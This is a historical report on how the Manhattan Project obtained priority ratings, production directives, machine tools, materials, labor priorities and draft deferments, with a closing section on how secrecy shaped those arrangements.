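By that autumn the project's orders sometimes competed with one another. When the WPB ordered the Imperial Brass Company to make thousands of brass cocks, a type of valve, for the contractor Kellex, it put them ahead of everything except the company's other Manhattan orders that were already on schedule, which had to stay on schedule.

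The WPB could also issue a directive in advance of an emergency. Even a short power interruption would have been disastrous for the reactors at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State. In September 1944 the WPB directed the Bonneville Power Administration to supply Hanford before any other customer in an emergency, whatever its contracts required, but Bonneville never had to do so.

### Getting a directive

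Requests for controlled metals and goods on a frozen schedule normally went through an Army Service Forces officer who represented the Army in the WPB division for the relevant industry. For most other items, the Washington Liaison Office worked with the WPB's Special Ratings Division and, from April 1943, kept a branch office next door to it.

The officials in Special Ratings understood the project better than most of their colleagues and usually issued a directive within a few hours of receiving a request. The branch office obtained more than a thousand overriding directives through that division alone.

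Steel had its own system. The WPB's Steel Division issued "Series 5" directives, its highest kind, to mills and foundries solely for the District's benefit. A mill that received one had to ship the steel by a given date, regardless of everything except other Series 5 directives for the same product. In April 1945, one directive ordered the Carnegie-Illinois Steel Corporation to send 98 tons of steel bar to the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers. The WPB asked the mill to report any appreciable delay this caused other customers.

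There were about 1,200 of these directives. Landon-Lane and Rockoff note that the Controlled Materials Plan was supposed to exclude special efforts to speed metal to individual projects. The District seems to have been a very large exception. Its allotments entitled it to a quantity of steel, and Series 5 directives got that steel delivered by a particular day.

### Appeals with a 24-hour limit

Another agency could object to a directive, and the dispute sometimes took a long time to settle. In his January 1944 letter to Nelson, Patterson complained that publicity for landing craft and high-octane gasoline had begun to affect the project. He wanted Nelson to issue a statement to the WPB putting the project ahead of all other programs.

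By May the project's plants had reached a stage where even short delays could do serious harm. On 17 May Colonel F. R. Denton of the Army Service Forces set up a faster procedure. If Groves or Johnson signed a statement that a request was an emergency, the Army's representative at the WPB had to try to get it approved within 24 hours. If he failed, he had to appeal at once and try to win the appeal within another 24 hours.

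The appeal went to different people depending on whose work was in the way.

| Work in conflict with the project's order | Where the appeal went |
|---|---|
| Another technical service of the Army Service Forces | The Requirements Division of the Army Service Forces |
| The Army Air Forces | The War Department General Staff |
| The Navy or the Maritime Commission | The Executive Committee of the ANMB |
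| A civilian agency | The executive vice chairman of the WPB |

Suppose the Navy's pumps are ahead of the project's on the frozen schedule and the Navy will not give way. Groves signs the statement on Monday morning. If the Army's man at the WPB has no agreement by Tuesday morning, he takes the case to the ANMB and tries to get an answer by Wednesday.

The Manhattan District later described this as a way to ensure its order went onto the schedule whatever the conflict. But Denton had only told the representatives to get approval "if possible" and to "endeavor" to win on appeal, so the ANMB could still have decided for the Navy. He also wrote that the District had been getting almost everything on time through normal procedure, its AAA power and directives, and that only a few recent cases had dragged on. He was well placed to know, though his own division had helped obtain many of the directives.

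### Machine tools and capital equipment

Machine tools, such as the lathes and milling machines that factories use to shape metal, had a separate ranking. The armed services received three-quarters of the output. The ANMB periodically published a list that gave each program a quota and an urgency standing, a kind of priority rating. On 16 March 1943 the WPB gave the District the standing "No. 1 – Miscellaneous."

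The WPB froze toolmakers' schedules based on both urgency standings and ordinary ratings. Even with its No. 1 standing, the District often needed a directive. In January 1945, for example, the WPB directed the Bridgeport Machine Company to produce three milling machines for the project in less than two weeks, ahead of any orders with higher standings or ratings.

The WPB's Directive 23, dated 2 June 1943, required the board to investigate and approve purchases of machine tools and other capital equipment before an agency could rate them. Later that month J. A. Krug, the WPB's program vice chairman, exempted purchases made by the District or on its account.

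The exemption applied to equipment that the government would own. If a private supplier would keep the machines and a certificate covered more than $500 worth of them in total, the WPB still had to approve it. The exemption spared the District an investigation of its own purchases, and presumably some awkward questions about what the machines were for.

### How much special treatment the project received

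Between October 1942 and March 1946 the project received AAA certificates worth more than $77 million. That averages about $1.83 million a month over the 42 months, although the Manhattan District, using the same dates, gave the average as about $2.2 million.

A monthly average of $2.2 million would fit a period of 35 months, the time from October 1942 to the end of the war in August 1945, so the calculation may have left out the months after the war. If it did, the average is slightly too high for wartime, because the total still includes certificates from those later months.

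AAA ratings covered a fairly small part of the project's spending. Bush's December 1942 estimate of $400 million, which turned out to be far too low, was still more than five times the value of the AAA ratings. But dollar value is a poor measure of how much the ratings mattered, because a certificate for a $500 valve may save weeks on a whole plant that cannot start without it. A few large orders could also raise the total sharply. On 5 April 1944, two AAA ratings for equipment from one Allis-Chalmers plant came to $9.8 million, about an eighth of the total for the whole period.

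From October 1944 to February 1945, a period the District considered typical, the project received $9 million of the $22 million in AAA ratings issued, or 41 percent. The rest of the Army received $5 million, and the Navy, the Maritime Commission and all other programs together received $8 million. The project's share averaged $1.8 million a month, very close to the corrected average.

The AAA totals also leave out the value of the directives. The WPB issued several thousand scheduling and diversion directives for the District between February 1943 and November 1945. These may include some or all of the 1,200 for steel and the thousand or more from the Special Ratings Division, so adding the figures together could count some directives twice. The District called itself the greatest single beneficiary of directives in the war effort.

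Some of this special treatment made up for the project's own late ordering. The U.S. Naval Institute warned that when requests for special ratings became numerous in any field, there was usually a basic problem that needed correcting, and this was true of the District. Its main contractors and scientists knew that they were working on the country's top-priority job and that someone would get them whatever they needed. Research, construction and production also overlapped, so new requirements kept turning up late. The result was a stream of last-minute purchases, nearly all of which needed a AAA rating, a directive or other special help.

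The WPB and the Army Service Forces constantly complained about this. The District told its field officers to place orders as soon as they knew what they needed, and to request high priority only for items whose early delivery was essential. Field officers, and then the Washington Liaison Office, checked each request for a directive before it went further.

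## Plants, machine tools and materials diverted from other war work

The project took over much of the work of several manufacturers despite the screening of requests in Washington. These companies made pumps, valves, transformers, instruments and bellows to unusual specifications, and the Manhattan District often had no other supplier. In 1944 it filled their order books, put its own people in some of their plants, and in one case took skilled workers from other war production.

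### The Allis-Chalmers Hawley plant

K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, separated uranium-235 by pumping a uranium gas through a series of porous barriers. It needed thousands of special pumps, which officials called blowers. At the end of 1941 nobody had a pump entirely satisfactory for work on that scale, according to *Chapter X. The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*, part of the government's 1945 account of the project. Allis-Chalmers, a Milwaukee machinery company, later made the blowers at the government-owned Hawley plant. It also made transformer reactors there, which are electrical coils, not nuclear reactors.

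Production fell badly behind. When officials pressed for deliveries in July 1943 and again in March 1944, Allis-Chalmers raised the conflict between making the project's equipment and making its own standard products for other customers. After meetings with the company, the WPB froze two schedules, one for 810 blowers by 10 August and one for 120 reactors a month from April through July. The District also issued the two large AAA ratings of 5 April 1944, $2.5 million for blowers and $7.3 million for reactors.

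By July the plant was clearly going to miss its dates. The WPB issued an overriding directive, but production still lagged. Late that month, representatives of Allis-Chalmers, the District, the WPB, the Navy and the Maritime Commission met in Milwaukee and concluded that the Hawley plant needed more workers. On 4 August the WPB issued another directive, which moved about 300 machinists there from the company's main plant.

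The ratings had failed because the Hawley plant was by then working entirely on the blowers, so there was no other customer's order for a higher rating to displace. An AAA rating could still speed up a casting from a supplier, and a frozen schedule could keep new work out, but neither gave the plant more machinists. Krug (1945) reported in *War Production in 1944* that manpower was the only really tight resource that year, and that even this shortage was mostly a lack of particular skills at particular plants. Krug, who had exempted the District's machine tools from review in 1943, was by then chairman of the WPB.

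The August directive also covered the 4,880 blowers still on order and scheduled them through March 1945, which meant roughly 600 or 700 a month. The earlier schedule, if it ran from the beginning of April 1944 to 10 August, had called for about 200 a month. The plant had failed to reach that rate and now had to triple it. The Manhattan District did not record how many blowers the plant delivered after the machinists arrived, so it is hard to say how much time the machinists saved.

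The District also did not record what the 300 had been making. The Navy and the Maritime Commission presumably sent people to Milwaukee because some of it was ship machinery. A delay in that work could have delayed other work at a shipyard, which needed its parts in order. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943) explains that the main machinery had to reach the yard in time to go into the hull, with the pumps and other auxiliaries arriving in sequence around it.

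### More than 100 AAA orders at Thordarson

Thordarson Electric of Chicago made transformers, chokes and filters, which convert or smooth electric current. The District thought no other company in the country could match their quality, and Thordarson had designed many of them specially for the project. Almost every section of the project bought from it. In the spring of 1944, several contractors and the WPB asked the District to resolve the situation at the plant, and a survey found more than 100 AAA-rated Manhattan orders there.

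Thordarson did not know what to do with the AAA ratings. Each contractor and area officer told the company that his own job was the most important in the war effort. Thordarson reported to the WPB's Radio and Radar Division, but the division had issued none of these ratings and knew nothing about them. Lieutenant Colonel Johnson's Washington office was supposed to report every AAA rating to the WPB's priorities chief, so the information evidently did not get from him to the division.

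Suppose Thordarson could finish 20 orders a month (an invented figure) and held 100 AAA orders, all due this month. Lower-rated orders would wait five months, but the rating would not rank the 100 AAA orders against each other. Under the 1942 rules for ties, the order with the earliest delivery date would go first. A spare transformer due on Monday would go ahead of one due on Tuesday, even if a whole building at Oak Ridge could not start without the second. The District could not raise the second transformer's rating, because AAA was the highest.

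This was another case of priorities inflation, but this time a single customer had caused it. Each rating may well have been justified, since an officer had to show that the item would otherwise arrive too late. But a hundred officers could each show that honestly without knowing about the others' requests.

The District's procedures made this more likely. The request form it used in October 1942 included a question about whether the applicant could get the item by rescheduling its own orders at the same plant. Colonel Marshall told his officers to answer for their own area or contractor, so an officer in Boston did not have to consider what Berkeley had ordered. Johnson's office saw requests from everywhere, but it apparently did not compare them plant by plant. If it had, the AAA orders at Thordarson probably would not have passed 100.

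The District used directives as well as ratings to get transformers from Thordarson, and for about 12 months it scheduled virtually everything the plant made. After several visits and a good deal of pressure from Washington and the Chicago area office, it got deliveries that it considered satisfactory on the whole. The District said it tried hard to limit interference with other important programs, and it occasionally investigated a case and let some production go to other customers.

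### Valves, instruments and bellows

Valves from the Duriron Company of Dayton, Ohio, became critical in the summer of 1944, and the Manhattan District reserved about 95 percent of the company's alloy-steel machining capacity and a considerable part of its foundry. A District representative stayed in the plant until July 1945 to help with scheduling, materials, production equipment and labor.

In Duriron's case, the Manhattan District also named the competing programs, which included high-octane gasoline, chemicals for heavy ammunition, and rayon cord for tires. Representatives of the company, the WPB and the other services met many times, in Washington and at the plant, to settle the conflicts. The District recorded that they succeeded, but not who gave way. With 95 percent of the machining reserved for the bomb, though, the other programs had to share the remaining 5 percent, find another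 supplier or wait.

Both Duriron and Allis-Chalmers of Milwaukee were on the WPB's list of critical foundries and forge shops in May 1945. The board was worried about whether the two companies had enough capacity for war production in general, so the District was using capacity that others also wanted.

The District took a large percentage of production at Leeds and Northrup, a Philadelphia instrument maker. As at Thordarson, nearly every part of the project had orders there. The District wanted someone with technical training to handle its work full time, and the company assigned E. B. Estabrook, one of its top officials. Once he had security clearance, he represented the District inside his own company and coordinated its schedules, priorities and labor.

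From June 1944 until late 1945, the District closely controlled all production at Leeds and Northrup. Its AAA orders there averaged more than $100,000 a month for over two years, for a total of at least $2.4 million. That was only about 3 percent, by value, of all the AAA certificates the project received, yet orders of this size were enough to dominate a specialized factory.

Fulton Sylphon of Knoxville, Tennessee, was one of the main producers of bellows, flexible metal parts that can move without letting gas leak. The project had special requirements, and in the spring of 1944 late deliveries threatened to delay it seriously. The District's orders had tied up the entire industry, so it could not move the work to a competitor. It put a representative in Fulton Sylphon's plant for eight months to speed up production.

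The District played much the same role at all these firms. A priority rating helped when the project was one customer among many, but once Manhattan orders made up most of a plant's work, the District had to decide which of them mattered most, find the missing materials and recruit workers.

### First claim on Bonneville's electricity

The September 1944 directive gave Hanford first claim on electricity in a power emergency, so it would divert power from other users only if an emergency occurred. The Bonneville Power Administration also supplied electricity from Columbia River dams to other war industries nearby. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the Defense Plants Corporation, a government body that financed war factories, was setting up new metal and chemical plants to use this power when it asked Bonneville in January 1943 to supply a "mystery load" at Hanford.

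The District first asked Bonneville to take every practical precaution, including installing automatic relays and switching equipment solely to protect Hanford. These precautions reduced the risk of an interruption, but they did not help in a serious emergency in which Bonneville had too little power for Hanford and all its other contract customers.

After a series of meetings, the WPB, the Army Service Forces and Bonneville agreed on a directive for power failures, when officials would have had no time to settle a dispute. It covered all the 230,000-volt power Hanford required, as far as Bonneville's existing equipment allowed.

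Because Bonneville never had to use the directive, its other customers lost only some security. The directive shows how far the government was prepared to go for the bomb, but it diverted no war production.

### Using silver, transferred equipment and secondhand tools

The District also tried to avoid taking materials from other programs. Its electromagnetic plant for separating uranium needed huge magnet coils, and winding them with copper would have seriously interfered with other war production, particularly of artillery shells, so the District borrowed silver from the Treasury instead. It first estimated that it would need 6,000 tons but eventually used about 14,700, worth about $250 million. A few other war plants had borrowed silver, but only very small amounts.

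The Manhattan District got nearly all of the project's construction equipment by transfer from current or finished building jobs run by the Corps of Engineers or other agencies. It had more than 12,000 pieces in use at one time, and buying them new would have heavily burdened manufacturers. It also took over tools, office furniture and supplies that the government already owned. Where it could, it built with composition board instead of lumber, and with brick, concrete and tile instead of steel.

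The project sometimes gathered materials in small lots from many suppliers. It once collected 80,000 pounds of stainless steel for laboratory equipment from wholesale and retail warehouses, two, three or four pieces at a time, so no mill had to change its schedule.

Machine tools were harder to find. The project acquired about 5,000 new ones and about 4,000 used ones, including 17 from England. The Manhattan District reported that it obtained at least a dozen used tools for every request to the WPB for faster delivery of a new one. If so, it made no more than about 330 such requests during the whole project. A request could cover several tools, but most of the new ones probably arrived without special intervention in the toolmaker's schedule, helped by the project's No. 1 urgency standing.

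The largest single find came from the Brewster Aeronautical plant on Long Island. Early in 1944 Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, wanted 70 machine tools almost immediately, ranging from boring mills and lathes to power saws. Manufacturers quoted four to six months for delivery. The District thought other important programs were bound to suffer if the War Production Board diverted new tools to Los Alamos, so the Washington Liaison Office looked for used ones.

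The office learned from contacts in the Navy and the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lending agency, that Brewster was losing its airplane contracts. The plant had hundreds of tools, which other agencies also wanted. While the office negotiated, mainly with the Navy, it kept Army trucks waiting outside and stationed an officer in the plant to stop anyone else from removing the tools it had chosen. It got all 70 by compromising on some points and helping the other claimants find what they needed. It later took more from Brewster for Oak Ridge, and the whole transfer was worth $600,000.

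These tools were already built, so the transfer did not disrupt a toolmaker's production, but another program could have used them. The same was true of a piece of manufacturing equipment that the District diverted from a shipment to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government eventually agreed, and the District replaced the equipment before the Soviets had prepared their shipping instructions, so they probably lost no time.

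The District could also reduce a conflict by helping manufacturers produce more. It found new suppliers, ordered fewer kinds of items, and provided production equipment and workers to enlarge plants. It did this especially for electronic parts, valves, vacuum tubes and glassware such as Geiger tubes. Other war agencies often benefited from the added capacity, so counting only the orders that the project delayed would overstate how much it hindered them.

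### How much the project interfered with other programs

Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson wrote to Donald Nelson on 31 January 1944 that the bomb project's needs for equipment, materials and labor had not proved large enough, or of the right kind, "to interfere seriously with other important programs." He was more worried about the publicity for landing craft and high-octane gasoline, which he thought was holding up the project.

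His worry about publicity was reasonable. The WPB could not announce that a secret project outranked everything else, so newspapers published a ranking that left it out. *U.S. War Priorities*, a press report from Washington of 11 April 1944, described heavy artillery and landing craft as the most urgent items in the production program. A scheduling officer who believed that would have seen little reason to delay landing craft for an unexplained order of pumps.

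Patterson's reassurance is harder to accept. He was asking Nelson to put the project ahead of every other program, a request that was easier to make if the others had little to lose. He also wrote before most of the supplier cases. The trouble at Thordarson and Fulton Sylphon came to a head that spring, the District reserved most of Duriron's machining that summer, and the machinists left the main Allis-Chalmers plant in August. High-octane gasoline, one of the programs Patterson named, was among those competing for Duriron's valves a few months later.

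In 1947 the Manhattan District acknowledged that the project's last-minute purchases tended to upset production in various plants and delay other important programs. The War Production Board and the Army Service Forces complained about this, even though the Army Service Forces were also helping the District get its directives.

The District compiled this history partly to show its regard for other war work, so its general statements about keeping interference to "an absolute minimum" are fairly weak evidence. But it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the delays or the complaints.

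Patterson could still have been right about the war effort as a whole. Krug put American munitions production in 1944 at $61.3 billion. The project's AAA certificates totaled $77 million over three and a half years, about an eighth of one percent of that year's output. This comparison is only a rough guide to scale, because the project also used directives and ordinary ratings. Krug also thought the country had largely overcome its shortages of materials and factory space by 1944, which would have made delays easier for most programs to absorb.

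The damage would have fallen mainly on customers who needed the same few specialized suppliers. A landing craft program could easily spare a tiny fraction of the nation's steel, but a gasoline refinery that needed an alloy-steel valve from Duriron in the summer of 1944 was in a much worse position.

It is difficult to find out how long any of them waited. Other priority disputes led to public complaints. According to Time, Patterson charged that the synthetic rubber program's overriding priority had badly hurt production of 100-octane gasoline and left training planes grounded. Harold Ickes, the petroleum administrator, joined in the attack. Patterson evidently understood that giving one program top priority could harm another.

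The sources consulted for this report contain no comparable complaint about the Manhattan District from the landing craft, gasoline or shipbuilding programs. This is weak evidence that the project did them little harm, because most of their managers did not know what the project was, and a company whose order slipped by a month might have been told only that the WPB had changed the schedule.

The completed request forms would be more useful because they listed the orders that a higher rating would delay, but the District reprinted only a blank form in its history.

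## Workers and draft deferments, 1943 to 1945

A priority rating did not allow a pump maker to take machinists from other employers or give its own machinists a reason to stay. The WPB could direct Allis-Chalmers to move machinists to its Hawley plant because the company already employed them. The contractors at Oak Ridge and Hanford, however, had to recruit tens of thousands of workers when almost everyone who wanted a job had one. *Allocating Labor Supply*, the manpower chapter of the Bureau of the Budget's history, reports that unemployment fell from about 9 million in July 1940 to 780,000 in September 1943.

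### Who controlled labor

The War Manpower Commission (WMC), created in April 1942, set policy for civilian labor. It had taken over the United States Employment Service, whose local offices matched workers with jobs. The Selective Service System ran the military draft through about 6,500 local boards, which decided whom to call up and whom to defer. Selective Service was part of the WMC for a year, until Congress made it independent again in December 1943.

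A draft board could put a man in the Army, but no agency could order a civilian to take or keep a job. Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law in January 1944 and again in January 1945. Unions and employers opposed such a law, and Congress never passed one. The War Manpower Commission therefore relied on voluntary compliance until the end of the war.

The main tool for keeping workers in place was the certificate of availability. Employers in essential industries agreed not to hire a worker from another essential employer unless he had a certificate from his old employer or the Employment Service. A worker who left the project without one was supposed to wait 60 days before taking another job, but he could avoid the wait by getting himself fired or asking the Employment Service for a certificate. In November 1943, the Service's offices in San Diego, San Francisco and Los Angeles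 turned down fewer than one request in ten.

### Turnover at Oak Ridge and Hanford

The project's contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, according to the Manhattan District. Of these, 84,547 worked in construction and 40,763 in operations and research. The count leaves out soldiers and the employees of ordinary suppliers. Construction employment reached about 46,600 at Oak Ridge that April and about 43,800 at Hanford in June.

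Keeping the workforce at that size took constant hiring. Between April and June 1944, an average of 20 percent of Hanford's construction workers left each month. At that rate the chemical company du Pont, which built and ran Hanford, had to hire nearly 8,800 people a month to keep its workforce at its peak. Construction turnover at Oak Ridge averaged 17 percent a month from February to April. Builders are used to moving on when a job ends, so some of this turnover was normal. The workers who operated the plants stayed longer. Tennessee Eastman, which operated the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, lost 6.6 percent of its workers a month in early 1945, while American manufacturers in general had lost about 8 percent in September 1943.

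Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project*, read the District's charts as showing about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. He estimated that about 485,000 of these took place by August 1945, assuming contractors replaced 17 percent of the workforce every month. Both figures count hires, so a carpenter who quit and was rehired counts twice.

At Hanford, three people resigned for every one the contractor fired. Illness was the most common reason for resigning, at 26 percent, and the District blamed excessive dust for a quarter of those illnesses. Another 14 percent left for a different job, 13 percent complained of working conditions and 7 percent of living conditions. Only 2 percent gave wages as the reason. Absenteeism accounted for about three-quarters of the firings.

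These categories probably understate how much people disliked living there, since someone who resigned "to move to another location" may have left because they disliked it. Exit interviews at both sites showed that workers missed the amenities of an ordinary town. Robert Bubenzer, a supervisor at Hanford, described barbed wire, heavy drinking and husbands separated from their wives. "It was almost like being in prison," he told an interviewer in 1986. A reader quoted his remarks beneath Wellerstein's article.

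The Army built housing and recreation halls, opened nursery schools and subsidized transportation. It persuaded merchants in nearby towns to stay open at night so that workers would not take a day off to shop. Interviewers tried to talk good workers out of leaving, or offered them another job on the same site.

Longer hours often attracted and kept more workers because they meant more pay. In August 1943 du Pont cut the working week at Hanford from 58 hours to 48, against Groves's advice, and turnover rose sharply among electricians, steamfitters and workers in other scarce trades. In September Groves ordered a 54-hour week, after which turnover fell and recruiting improved.

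### First call on new workers

The government could still influence which jobs workers heard about first. In June 1943 Oak Ridge needed about 300 laborers at once, and the laborers' union could not supply them. The War Manpower Commission (WMC) had already assigned a representative to help the contractors recruit in the Southeast, one of the few regions with spare labor. Employment offices there sent every suitable applicant to the project's interviewer before telling him about any other job. The representative could also release men from nonessential employers who did not want to lose them. The WMC later authorized a similar nationwide arrangement for Hanford.

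The Manhattan District called this the first use of a manpower priority. It may have been the first formal arrangement for one employer, but *Allocating Labor Supply* found that many local offices had been informally favoring essential plants since 1942.

In July 1943 Under Secretary Patterson asked for the two main construction jobs, Oak Ridge and Hanford, to come first. That September the government introduced formal labor priorities on the West Coast, where aircraft plants were badly short of workers. Local committees ranked plants by urgency, and employment offices sent workers to the plants at the top. The system spread to other regions and covered the whole country by July 1944.

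The project's claim on workers became stronger as the system spread. On 2 May 1944 Patterson signed a letter calling the Manhattan projects the most urgent and important activities in the country. He wrote that getting the plants built and running came first and that "this priority is above that of any other activity." Lawrence Appley, the WMC's deputy chairman, countersigned the letter, which mattered because the WMC, not Patterson, ran the employment offices. On 21 June the WMC gave the project its Number 1 priority in recruiting, and a further instruction in November confirmed that the project came first both locally and when recruiters crossed regional lines.

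The WPB's Production Executive Committee issued the National Production Urgency List, which guided these decisions. The list sorted war programs into numbered bands, with Rating I the highest. WMC officials used it to set manpower priorities, and the WPB used it to schedule production and issue directives. The Manhattan District recorded that every edition put the project in Rating I. By the May 1945 edition, the project shared that rating with certain aircraft carriers but took precedence in any conflict with them.

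If a carrier yard and a Manhattan contractor both needed welders that month, the employment office was supposed to offer a welder the Manhattan job first. If he turned it down, the office could offer him the carrier job, which he could also refuse.

Priority helped most when recruiters were there to promote the jobs in person. Du Pont sent paid recruiters around the country on routes chosen by the War Manpower Commission, and they interviewed applicants in local employment offices. In one month at the end of 1943, Hanford hired more than 9,000 people. The Employment Service's own staff, who had many other employers to serve, accounted for only 12 percent of them.

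### Electricians, machinists and pay

By June 1944 ordinary recruiting could not supply the 2,500 extra electricians that Oak Ridge and Hanford needed to stay on schedule. Patterson and Groves worked out a plan with Edward J. Brown, president of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, to borrow electricians from other employers for 90 days. The electrical contractors' national association agreed to help, and the War Department publicized the need. The plan supplied the electricians within months. The transfers were voluntary, so the plan depended on Brown's standing with his members and on employers' willingness to lend workers.

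Higher pay helped too, but the Manhattan District needed permission to offer it. Wartime controls generally capped wages at 15 percent above their January 1941 level. A shortage of electricians at Oak Ridge was threatening to delay K-25, and the District, the union and the contractors wanted to raise their pay from $1.50 an hour to $1.625, which exceeded the cap. The Wage Adjustment Board approved the raise after the War Manpower Commission, the Army and the Navy certified that the work was important and urgent.

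Common laborers at Hanford earned $1.00 an hour because local farms paid at least that much. Laborers at Oak Ridge earned 50 cents until mid-1943 and 62.5 cents a year later. Hanford mechanics with three months of good attendance received a bonus equal to the cost of their trip to the site, and a second bonus after three more months. Some scientists asked for more pay than the District thought they were worth, and it agreed because it could not do without them.

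Late in 1944 Los Alamos needed 190 more machinists and toolmakers. In October 1943 the WMC had authorized its regional directors to certify certain workers as available to the project, even if their employers were doing other urgent war work and objected. A certified worker could still turn the job down. The District sent out teams, each with an Army officer, a recruiter and a security agent, and filled the 190 places in a month.

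Other war programs lost these 190 men. The number was small, but experienced toolmakers would have been hard to replace in 1944.

### Agreements with the unions

The project relied on the building trades unions of the American Federation of Labor for most of the skilled craftsmen who built its plants. The understanding was that contractors would hire union members as long as the unions could supply them. When the unions ran short, a contractor could hire anyone, but the new worker generally had to join the union.

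Groves made an exception for common laborers at Oak Ridge in December 1943. The government was paying to find these men and bring them to the site, and the District thought it improper to recruit members for a union at public expense.

Labor disputes caused little lost time overall. The Manhattan District counted 51 work stoppages on construction through the end of 1946, 32 of them at Oak Ridge, and put the loss at a tenth of one percent of potential working time. The most common cause was a dispute between crafts over whose members should do a job.

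A union that wanted to represent the plants' permanent workers would normally have gone to the National Labor Relations Board, whose public hearings might have revealed how many people worked there and what they did. On 6 December 1944 Patterson, Groves and James Byrnes, the director of war mobilization, met leaders of the electrical workers' and the firemen and oilers' unions at the White House. The unions agreed to postpone their hearings if they could represent their members in grievances.

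The unions got less than they had bargained for. The Army insisted that anyone representing a worker had to be an employee of the same contractor. Carbide and Carbon Chemicals, which ran K-25, would not accept even a union steward, and in March 1945 Colonel Nichols decided that the company did not have to deal with the unions at all. Relations in the K-25 power house got worse, and in June Carbide fired 15 employees after a walkout. Groves had needed the unions' consent to put off the hearings, and he risked losing it by giving them so little in return.

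### Draft deferments

The draft was the only part of the labor system that could compel people, and at first it worked against the project. Physicists and chemists were often young and single, and draft boards preferred to take such men. The work was so new that almost the only people with relevant training were a small group of professors and people who had just left college.

The law prohibited blanket deferments, so each man's local board had to decide his case. Until late 1943 the District mostly left contractors to request deferments themselves, and told them to hire fathers, whom the boards were not yet drafting. Groves personally supported 31 cases involving young scientists and technicians.

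That policy became unworkable when boards started drafting fathers in October 1943 and the government ended deferments for dependents in December. The District then set up a panel of three Army officers to review requests from its contractors. At supplier plants that also worked for other agencies, its staff had to find out which employees were making the project's equipment before recommending anyone for deferment.

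From January 1944 a man under 22 could get an occupational deferment only with the support of his state's draft director. The project obtained 566 of these exceptions by mid-May, all for young scientists in research or operations. The government extended the restriction to men under 26 that spring and to men under 30 in February 1945. By then the District was one of 16 agencies that could certify requests, with a quota of 6,000. It certified more than 5,700 men under 30 by the end of August.

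Draft boards could still refuse deferments that the Manhattan District recommended. The District had no authority over them, and secrecy prevented it from explaining exactly what a man did. Officials nevertheless accepted its recommendations in the great majority of cases. A Selective Service survey in June 1945 ranked the District first among 16 agencies for supporting only deserving cases.

Between December 1943 and December 1946, the Manhattan District approved 61,219 deferment applications. This count includes renewals, so the number of men was smaller. Nearly 15,000 of the original applications were for men whom the Army had rejected or would use only for limited service. The District wanted them deferred because a deferment gave it some control over them. Under a December 1944 rule, a man who left his deferred job without his draft board's consent could lose the deferment, and the Army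 agreed to take such "job jumpers" even if they did not meet its physical standards. *Allocating Labor Supply* reports that the Army inducted about 45,000 job jumpers nationally by June 1945. The Army usually sent them to camp briefly and then offered to let them return to their old jobs as reservists, and few refused.

### Scientists in uniform

If a draft board took someone the project needed, the District could often get him back as a soldier. In May 1943 the Army Service Forces approved a Special Engineer Detachment of 334 enlisted men. Drafted technical workers could go straight into it and return to the same work.

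The detachment also gave the District access to men already in the Army. Its recruiters interviewed soldiers at camps and in the Army's college training program, searched a national register of scientists, and asked companies about former employees who had joined up. By the time of the Hiroshima bombing they had individually selected more than 3,500 scientific and technical men.

The Army could have discharged these men to take civilian jobs, but the District feared this would cause resentment and draw attention to the project. Keeping them in uniform also kept them under military discipline. From June 1944 the District could transfer several hundred of them to the Enlisted Reserve Corps, which let them work as civilians while remaining under Army control.

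Tennessee Eastman could not find enough trained engineers to run the electromagnetic plant, so in January 1944 Groves arranged to borrow naval officers with backgrounds in engineering, chemistry and physics. More than 140 were on duty by July. Most worked under the company's civilian managers, but unlike the electricians and laborers around them, the officers could not quit.

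## Secrecy and the use of government powers, 1942 to 1945

Whenever the Manhattan District claimed scarce workers, metal or machine time, it gave someone outside the project a reason to ask what the resources were for. A priority rating worked only if the people handling an order could see it, and a very high rating on an unexplained order was likely to make them curious.

The project's leaders had good reasons to avoid attracting curiosity. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, they wanted to keep Germany and Japan from learning that the Allies were interested in atomic weapons, and to avoid spurring the Germans to work faster. They also feared spies and saboteurs, and they wanted the bomb to come as a surprise. These aims did not require hiding the project from the American government, but the leaders could not trust all of the thousands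 of officials and suppliers to keep quiet.

### An ordinary rating as cover

The base rating was the hardest thing to hide, because it appeared on every purchase order. If the project had carried AAA on everything, lumber dealers and nail makers across the country would have seen that one Army construction job outranked landing craft and aircraft. That would have interested even an enemy agent who knew no physics. With AA-3, the orders looked like those of any other war construction job.

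The Manhattan District later explained that officials had kept the overall rating equal to that of other war construction "in order not to attract undue attention to the project." They relied on exceptions for urgent orders.

This explanation may overstate how much they planned. Marshall tried and failed to get a higher priority in the summer of 1942, and the Joint Chiefs' rule on construction was an obstacle. But Groves's later requests fit the explanation fairly well. Over the General Electric order, he asked only for the power to rate single orders AA-1. The later increases in the base rating came when other construction projects were also moving up, so the project still did not stand out.

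Neither Nichols's written request for an AA-3 rating nor the August 1942 order that created the Manhattan District mentioned uranium. The request was two sentences long and called the work only the "D.S.M. project." The order described an engineer district "without territorial limits" that would supervise whatever projects the Chief of Engineers assigned to it.

### One officer who could vouch for an order

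AAA ratings were harder to disguise, because the WPB normally wanted detailed reasons for each one. Explaining truthfully why a plant needed thousands of special blowers would have revealed a good deal about the plant. The compromise left these ratings to Lieutenant Colonel Johnson of the Washington Liaison Office, so the officials who received his reports had to take his word for the equipment's purpose.

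The government used Johnson in the same way when it ranked plants for labor. Before giving a plant the project's top rating on the WPB's urgency list of May 1945, a local committee's chairman was supposed to get a statement from the Army's representative that Johnson had recommended it. The Navy had a similar procedure for four secret projects of its own, listed as A, B, Cadillac and ALMA.

The list was a restricted document, so committee members could not show it to outsiders, but it named the Manhattan District Project openly. By the last months of the war, officials around the country knew that something called the Manhattan District came first, but very few knew why.

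### Gas, freight cars and Canadian orders

Johnson could protect a supplier only if someone asked him about it. When another agency ranked factories or shipments using its own information, it could easily place the project's suppliers too low.

In late December 1944 and January 1945, severe cold in the Midwest increased the demand for natural gas. Valves in the supply mains froze, and frost inside the pipes restricted the flow. The WPB had ranked factories that used gas by their importance to the war, to guide decisions about which to cut off. Two special classes ranked above Class VII, the highest normal class. VII-A was for especially urgent users, and VII-B was for vital manufacturers whose long processes could not stand even a short interruption.

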